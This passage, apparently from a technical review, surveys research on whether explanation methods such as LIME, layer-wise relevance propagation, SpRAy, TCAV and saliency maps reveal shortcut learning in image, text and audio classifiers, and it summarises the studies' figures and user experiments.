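The explanations probably helped, but the task was easy. Almost half of the students suspected that the classifier relied on snow after seeing only ten predictions, and both errors were consistent with that. Also, no group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time.

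Later papers sometimes present this planted flaw as a discovery. Delzer and Bender, for example, list it beside the horse classifier described below to argue that spurious correlations are common in popular datasets. But the snow correlation existed only because the original researchers chose 20 pictures to create it. Their experiment tested whether people can use an explanation, so it does not show how often real classifiers have such flaws.

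### Message headers in a text classifier

The same paper describes a flaw that nobody had planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from online discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that some of its predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

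To check whether the classifier would work on text from another source, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy on them was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages. It scored 88.6% on the original test messages, which was lower than the first version's score, so a developer comparing the two by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

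Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could use explanations to improve the classifier. In each of three rounds, a different worker looked at explanations of ten messages and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each set of three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

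The workers improved the classifier more when a program chose messages whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible than when it chose messages at random. Explanations of randomly chosen messages can repeat the same few words and miss a misleading word that appears elsewhere.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to subtle cues in the questioner's posture. Researchers now use "Clever Hans" to describe a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons.

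The best-known machine learning case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small local patterns as a long list of numbers. They performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

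The researchers compared them using *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from the model's output score. Each unit in the model passes its share of the score to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer, zᵢⱼ is the contribution to j from unit i in the previous layer, and k runs over all the units that feed j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1, the units that supplied them get relevances of 4.5 and 1.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, but it does not run the model on altered pictures.

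The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark had such a tag, and researchers had not noticed this for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture made the classifier miss the horse but barely changed the network's prediction. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, because they show that the tag affects the prediction. But they cover individual pictures, and only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so it cannot explain most of the classifier's success. Many of the other pictures came from riding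 competitions, where the classifier used hurdles and other surroundings.

It also recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". To measure reliance on context, the researchers divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the objects' bounding boxes by the average inside. The ratio was generally much lower for the neural network, though both models used a lot of context for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together.

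### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

Someone who looks at only a few heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that a heatmap may look sensible just because the picture lacks the spurious feature. For example, if a classifier uses a tag to recognize horses, its heatmap for a horse picture without the tag won't reveal the shortcut.

*Spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, addresses this by sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The program shrinks all heatmaps to the same size, calculates how similar each pair is, and groups the similar ones. A person then inspects the groups instead of every heatmap. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups, in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider, on hurdles and similar surroundings, on the tag in upright pictures, or on the tag in wide pictures.

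The method also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended rectangular pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When they extended the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly.

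SpRAy depends on heatmaps that differ clearly between the classifier's strategies. In a favourable example from Delzer and Bender, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white, and the heatmaps for zero formed two separate groups, one for colour and one for shape. In their own experiments, the method performed poorly on complex features and on groups of very unequal size.

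### Shortcuts in models trained without class labels

Researchers have since used relevance propagation to find similar problems in models that turn pictures into general-purpose lists of numbers. Developers train these models without labels for a particular task and build classifiers on top of them, so one shortcut can spread to many applications. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced the similarity of two pictures back to pairs of regions, one in each picture.

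They first built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, using chest X-rays from two sources. Its accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the older source correctly but reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative cases from the newer one. In the pairs of COVID-positive X-rays they show, PubMedCLIP's similarity score came from written annotations in both images.

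CLIP itself also relied on writing. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop is modest but confirms that the logo matters. Earlier work had already reported that classifiers use logos to recognise garbage trucks. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the truck itself, so the pictures alone do not determine whether a model learns this shortcut.

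### "What" as an anchor for "dog"

In their 2018 paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues found a shortcut in a system that answers questions about pictures. They showed it a photograph of a dog and asked, "What animal is featured in this picture?" It correctly answered "dog", but the anchor was the word "What". With that word fixed and the others replaced, the system still answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture, and when asked the nonsensical question "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

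The question about the floor is better evidence than the one about the flowchart because it has a sensible answer. The system had to answer the flowchart question even though no answer would be right. A likely explanation is that questions beginning with "What" often ask about the main object in a picture, but the researchers did not trace the behaviour to the training data.

The anchor also has exceptions. For example, the system answered "white" when asked "What color is the wall?" Replacing "animal" with similar words would rarely produce a question about colour, so such exceptions hardly affect the anchor's precision. The anchor is therefore evidence that the system often ignores most of the question, but not that it always does.

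### Painting objects out of the picture

A more direct approach is to edit the picture and see how the model responds. Recent image generators can do this by *inpainting*, or filling a gap with plausible scenery, which avoids the grey patches and hard edges of simpler edits. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used inpainting to test a version of YOLOv9 that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector found seals with enough confidence in 44 of the 76 test pictures.

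The researchers first replaced the seals with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 pictures (82%), so it was mostly responding to the animals. The paper gives an average confidence of 0.108 for the other eight pictures, but the detector only counts a detection if its confidence reaches 0.40. The figure probably averages all 44 pictures, counting those without a detection as zero. The average for the eight would then be about 0.59, not far below the 0.70 before editing.

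Next, they tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of these boats as seals. The researchers conclude that the detector confuses some textures and outlines of boats with those of seals. However, it still reported seals in 8 of the 24 pictures where the edit had removed the seal without adding a boat. The boats raised the rate of false detections from a third to a half, a small difference for so few pictures. Some detections may have been of real seals, because removing one animal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in another.

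In the last test, the researchers pasted the seals from each picture onto 15 generated backgrounds, including offices and city streets. The detector missed them in only 42 of the 660 resulting pictures (6.4%). Its miss rate was highest on beaches, at 31.8%, where sand or rocks sometimes hid parts of the seals. Together with the removal test, this is good evidence that the detector does not depend heavily on ice or water.

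Inpainting also has weaknesses. Similar-looking boats sometimes gave opposite results, and the results depend on the generator's settings and how accurately the program outlines the animal.

### Changing everything that does not matter

A *counterfactual explanation* makes the smallest change to an input that flips the classifier's label. It can expose a shortcut when the change affects a feature irrelevant to that label. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the counterfactual made a classifier label a face "smiling" by strengthening a watermark, without changing the mouth.

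By contrast, an *alterfactual explanation* changes the picture as much as possible without changing the label or the distance to the *decision boundary*, the point at which the label would flip. For the photograph of the dog, it might change the floor, the wall and the toaster. If everything around the dog changed except the lawn, that would suggest that the classifier depends on the lawn.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, trained a generator to produce alterfactual and counterfactual pictures for a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The alterfactual pictures changed the colour of the shoe or the width of the boot's shaft, and 96.2% kept their label. The counterfactual pictures added or removed the shaft, and 87.7% changed the label as intended.

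In one study, 131 people predicted the classifier's output for eight pictures, half of which it had labelled wrongly. Those who saw alterfactual explanations did significantly better than those who saw counterfactual explanations or none. But they were not significantly better at judging which features mattered to the classifier, perhaps because people without explanations already did this well. This limits what the study implies for finding shortcuts, because finding one requires working out that a particular feature matters when it should not.

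An alterfactual picture also shows only one combination of changes. If a darker shoe lowers the score for "boot" and a wider shaft raises it by the same amount, the distance to the decision boundary stays the same even though both features affect the score. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that the changed features are irrelevant.

### Comparing explanations with human judgment at scale

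If people mark the part of each picture that should matter, a program can check thousands of explanations against those marks. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, averages two measures over a dataset. The first is the area where the saliency map's highlighted region and the person's region overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The second, the *pointing game*, is the share of pictures in which the pixel with the highest saliency lies inside the person's region.

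Researchers planted a shortcut by adding a small coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit. A network trained on these pictures reached 99.6% accuracy, but its most important pixel was on the digit in only 4.8% of cases. For a network trained with random colours, the figure was 69.9%. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test pictures, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had been relying on the colours.

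A test with faces gave less clear results. Bang and colleagues trained one network on pictures in which hair colour almost always predicted whether the person was smiling, and another on balanced pictures. The most important pixel was on the mouth in 26.3% of cases for the balanced network and never for the biased one. But three more networks trained on balanced pictures, all 92 to 93% accurate, scored 84.0%, 39.0% and 0.2% on the same measure. The last, which scored almost as low as the biased network, mostly used the nose and the skin around it. A low score can therefore mean that the person who marked the relevant region made it too small.

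A high score can also mislead, because a network that recognises apples only by their red colour would still produce saliency maps that highlight the apple. Scores also depend on the method used to draw the saliency maps. Across 195 ImageNet models, the overlap measure ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another, so only scores from the same method are comparable.

### Conditions for finding a shortcut

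Explanations have revealed shortcuts most clearly when the shortcut was something they could mark, such as a tag, a logo or the word "Posting". A heatmap cannot separate a colour tint across the whole picture from the object it covers, because the tint has no specific location. People can also miss visible marks, and the blue strips around the aeroplanes went unnoticed until SpRAy grouped the heatmaps.

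The shortcut also has to occur in the inputs that someone inspects. A fifth of the horse pictures have the copyright tag, so a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture. If only 1% had the tag, the sample would need 299 pictures to reach a 95% chance.

Finally, someone has to recognise that the feature is irrelevant. Anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, and the crowd workers knew that "Host" has nothing to do with religion. Hurdles are harder to judge because they do make a horse more likely, and it may take a radiologist to judge a mark on an X-ray. Once someone suspects a feature, they can test whether the classifier uses it by editing the picture, as was done by adding the copyright tag to a picture of a sports car.

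## When explanations miss a shortcut or report one that is absent

A heatmap or an anchor can only mark what is in the picture. If a model uses a hospital tag to recognise children's hands in X-rays, someone could inspect its explanations for a hundred X-rays without the tag and see nothing wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations work when the user does not know which shortcut to look for. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show for each model.

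### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

The researchers trained networks to estimate a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to distinguish ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For instance, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They used the spurious score described earlier to confirm which models relied on the signal (a score above 0.85) and which relied on none of the three (below 0.1).

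They drew heatmaps with the plain gradient and three other methods that build on it. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the picture. *Integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

Three comparisons measure how useful the heatmaps would be:

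- **Known signal (K-SSD):** how closely the spurious model's heatmap for a tagged picture matches a map that marks only the tag. Higher is better.
- **Unknown signal (CCM):** how similar the spurious and the normal model's heatmaps are for pictures without the tag. If they are very similar, nothing would alert the user.
- **False alarm (FAM):** how similar the two models' heatmaps are for tagged pictures. If they are very similar, the normal model will seem to use the tag too.

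Each score is the structural similarity of two heatmaps, which is 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for hand X-rays. Its last row compares the normal model's heatmap for a tagged picture with a map that marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
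|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Normal model against a tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they mostly missed the blur even in blurred pictures.

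Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. The score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did look different. That difference would probably not help a user much. Two normal networks might also produce different heatmaps, but the tables do not include that comparison, and a user who has only one model cannot compare it with a normal one.

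An explanation can also indicate a shortcut that the model does not use. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient of the *normal* model matched the tag-only map slightly better than the spurious model's did (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who checked a suspected tag this way could reject a sound model. A tag has sharp edges and stands out from its surroundings, which may produce large gradients even if the tag hardly affects the label.

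### Concepts and influential training pictures

Adebayo and colleagues also tested *TCAV*, which measures whether a model uses a concept that the user has chosen. The user collects pictures that contain the concept, such as tagged X-rays, and the program finds the direction v in the network's internal values h that separates them from other pictures. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is

S = ∇ₕfₖ(h) · v,

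where fₖ is the score for the class. S is positive if moving the internal values in that direction raises the score.

TCAV distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones when the researchers chose the tag or the stripes as the concept, but not when they chose the blur. They also tried six medically relevant concepts, including the wrist and the finger joints, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of model. A user who had not thought of testing the tag would have had no warning. But TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

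The last method ranks training pictures by *influence*, an estimate of how much the error on one test picture would change if a given training picture were given more weight. If the test picture had the tag, the top of the spurious model's list contained more tagged training pictures. This clue helps only someone who picks a tagged test picture and notices the tags. A common quality measure for such lists, the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the test picture, also rose, which made the defective model look better.

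### Two hundred people rate the models

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

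| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model, and among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it. The explanations may still have had a small effect, because unwarned participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad or TCAV and 4 with predictions alone. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who gave that rating might well approve the model.

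Based on these results, the researchers advise users to check a suspected visible signal by explaining the score of the class it is thought to indicate, using pictures that contain the signal. A user who has no particular signal in mind does not know which pictures or which class to choose.

### What may carry over to anchors

The study did not include anchors, so their performance here can only be inferred. The main difficulty still applies, because an X-ray without the tag could have a valid anchor made of finger joints, even though a tag in another image would override those joints.

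Anchors might do better than heatmaps on tagged pictures. The search checks whether the label stays the same instead of using gradients, so a tag the model ignores should rarely enter an anchor except through sampling error. A tag the model uses probably would enter, though perhaps not alone. Suppose adding the tag changes the label in 90% of X-rays. The model then counts as spurious, but if the altered pictures behave similarly, the tag's precision is about 0.90 and the anchor needs another part, such as a wrist bone, to reach 0.95. A reader might then conclude that the model also uses anatomy.

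The blur would probably mislead users of anchors too. If a model recognises pugs by their blurred backgrounds, the anchor might contain a patch of blurred lawn, and users would naturally conclude that the model relies on grass rather than on blur.

### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they replaced the heatmaps in a toy example with pure noise, the known-signal score was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. Their images were simpler than X-rays, but the example shows that an uninformative heatmap can get a high similarity score.

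They proposed training a second classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The score is the second classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

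This idea comes from information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of model. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

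The hardest test uses pictures that lack the planted signal and belong to a class that was never paired with it. The table gives accuracy on those pictures for two sets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
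|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Influential training pictures | 86.0% | 82.9% | 70.7% | 61.5% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| Concepts | 57.8% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 63.6% | 56.6% |

For 3dshapes, the classifier could nearly always detect from a heatmap that a network relied on the signal, even though the signal was absent from the picture. Cardozo and colleagues say people would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

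This is compatible with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. The second classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which relied on exactly the signal in question. Someone with only one model has no such collection. The classifier also detects only that a model relies on a spurious signal, so an engineer would still have to identify the signal.

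The researchers had to know the signal to build the training data, although the paper's title refers to "unknown" correlations. Testing whether a classifier trained on squares can recognise models that rely on stripes would be closer to the real problem. It is also unclear what the classifier detected, because the spurious networks trained on different pictures from the normal ones, and any consistent side effect of that could have distinguished them.

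### Planted words in text

Text allows a cleaner test, because a shortcut can be a particular word and every method scores each word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second made-up word was also present. In the last, the order of two words determined the label, so "#0" before "#1" meant one class and the reverse meant the other.

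They added enough of these examples to make each training set 20% larger. The resulting models correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new examples containing planted words, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted words must therefore have determined the labels, and a good explanation should rank them highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top word for the simple version and the top two for the others.

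The table shows precision on long film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. It uses each method's better settings.

| Method | Model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
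| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Most methods find a single planted word, but do much worse when the shortcut depends on two. A precision of 0.50 can mean that the method found one of the two words every time and missed the other. The developer would then see only half of the rule and might draw the wrong conclusion. No method was best for both kinds of model, so a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

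Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient has one value for each number. A word's score can be either the average of these values or their length (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the values are 3 and −3, the average is 0 and the length is about 4.2. For BERT and a single planted word, the length gave a precision of 0.99 on the long reviews, while the average gave about 0.40.

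These results come from one training run per model, and every test text contained the shortcut. They show how well the methods work in favourable conditions.

### Whether heatmaps improve people's decisions

A heatmap that marks the right region is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied a classifier's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output for new pictures that had no heatmaps. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so practice with another kind could not affect the result.

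One task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, much like the one in the LIME study. Some participants studied *Grad-CAM* heatmaps, which use a late layer of the network to mark coarse regions of the image. After three sessions, they predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. Heatmaps that marked eye-catching regions, regardless of what the classifier used, did not help.

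These participants found a shortcut that nobody had named. Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the study with 200 people. Every picture of a husky or wolf has a background, so the clue was always visible, and participants only had to predict the classifier's output, not judge whether it was fit for use.

The benefit was smaller for a classifier that identified leaves (82.4% with Grad-CAM against 78.6% without) and disappeared for ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly (54.1% against 58.8%). Colin and colleagues' results therefore support using heatmaps to detect reliance on visible backgrounds, but not to explain errors in general.

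Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. A third of the test pictures had a correct label, a third had a wrong one, and a third contained small changes designed to fool the classifier.

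| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

*Extremal perturbation* searches for the pixels that best support the label and shows them as a heatmap. On dog breeds, people who saw these heatmaps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score, perhaps because the heatmaps made them overconfident on a task that most found hard.

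Heatmaps looked more useful when the researchers left out the manipulated pictures and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in ImageNet. People with only a confidence score then reached 84.8%, and those who also had a map reached up to 88.8%. But the map of the most prominent object, which does not depend on the classifier, also improved results. The maps may have helped by directing people's attention to the object, without revealing anything about the classifier.

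People with machine learning experience did not clearly benefit from explanations either. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), participants compared two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on wrongly labelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. For each of 12 pictures, participants chose the model they thought was more likely to be right.

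Participants chose correctly 67.8% of the time without explanations, 80.0% with SmoothGrad heatmaps during training only, and 48.9% with heatmaps during both training and testing. Neither difference from the result without explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the drop to 48.9% came close. The researchers also designed an ideal heatmap that revealed the answer through a simple pattern, but it raised accuracy only to 75.6%, which was not a significant increase either. Each of these figures has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The study also used mislabelled data and did not include a planted shortcut.

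Doctors have failed to make good use of explanations even when these did point to irrelevant features. The Hospitalist describes a trial in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with AI predictions, 226 with explanations and 231 without. Some of the models were deliberately biased, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that these models were using features such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased predictions still made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not restore their accuracy.

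Explanations also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps did not improve it significantly further (88.5%). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates the study as relatively reliable.

### Shortcuts without a location

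The planted blur covered only the background, not the dog, but other signals cover the whole picture. When a camera or website saves a photograph as a JPEG, it discards fine detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that image models use such traces as shortcuts when certain subjects tend to come with certain file settings or cameras. In a large collection of web photographs, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

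To test the cause, the researchers recompressed ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class, applied it to a varying share of that class's pictures, and gave the rest a random combination. A ResNet-50 trained with a share of 0% could barely detect the compression settings. As the share increased, the network's internal values carried more information about compression, and its accuracy on the original test pictures fell.

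The network's accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, so a developer with only such a test set would have seen the shortcut as an improvement. At 100%, the network's internal values grouped pictures by their compression and hardly at all by what they showed.

Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect on labels by changing which pictures share a compression setting. They labelled each test picture according to the most similar training pictures. In one condition, training pictures of the right class had the same setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the other condition, this was reversed. The score is

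Δ = |accuracy when the right class matches − accuracy when the wrong classes match|.

If a model's accuracy were 80% in the first case and 70% in the second, Δ would be 10 points, all due to compression. A model unaffected by compression would have a Δ of 0.

The effect also occurs in models that nobody manipulated. Networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet, where compression and subject are more closely linked, were consistently more sensitive than those trained on the standard one. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, was among the least sensitive models but was not completely immune. Networks trained to rely on compression also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, so they had apparently learned to use faint pixel traces in general.

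The study did not test explanation methods, but heatmaps and anchors would probably work poorly because, as with a colour tint, the traces are in a dog's fur as well as in the lawn. Saving the picture again with different settings and checking whether the predicted label changes is a more direct test and needs no explanation method.

Randomly changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to compression and cameras. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects also rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. For existing models, the researchers trained one extra layer to hide the compression setting, which also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Removing these traces has a drawback, because the more sensitive networks were better at telling generated pictures from real ones.

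### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer explanation methods for models that combine pictures and text have not solved the problem. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the MDETR network to answer questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One copy had to learn the spatial relation, while the other trained on pictures where every red square was to the left of the circle, so it could just count red squares. The second copy was always correct on such pictures, but scored 49% on pictures with red squares elsewhere, and only 8% on one type of question with two spatial conditions.

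The explanation methods did not show which of the two networks used the shortcut. MultiViz placed about 44% of the relevance on the correct objects for both. MultiSHAP placed more there for the network that used the shortcut (68.9%) than for the other (61.6%). EMAP, which estimates how much a model combines picture and text, attributed about 60% of the shortcut network's predictions to combining picture and text.

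The pictures cause part of the difficulty. If all the red squares are in the right place, a network that counts them uses most of the same objects as one that checks their position. Only the network that checks positions needs the blue circle, so the two heatmaps should differ there.

Methods that score concepts can also fail badly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers on data with a planted shortcut at four rates and scored 26 real concepts for pictures of faces. As a model relies more on the shortcut, the scores of real concepts should fall along with its accuracy on clean pictures. For one version of the PCBM method, the scores rose instead, with a correlation of −0.84 between score and accuracy. They were highest when the shortcut was always present in training and accuracy on clean pictures had collapsed.

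Pooling explanations over many inputs has given better results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. For images, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the heatmap over each labelled segment, such as "grass" or "sky", and lists the averages for a whole dataset. This revealed planted shortcuts even when few images contained them.

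Such methods depend on how they divide the picture. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that grouping whole heatmaps, as SpRAy does, assumes that a shortcut stays in roughly the same place. Using segments avoids this assumption but requires the shortcut to have its own segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their tagged pictures, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

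*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the shortcut in the training pictures. The researchers put a coloured patch on a varying share of the dogs in a small training set, then added it to test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. This links a suspicious prediction to its source, but a user would first need to come across a picture containing the patch.

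For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns that should not matter to the task, based on samples of the training data without their labels. For each pattern, the model writes a small program that checks whether a text contains it. A second language model then edits texts so that researchers can see how the classifier responds. Users no longer have to guess the shortcut, but any shortcut that the first model fails to propose will still go untested.
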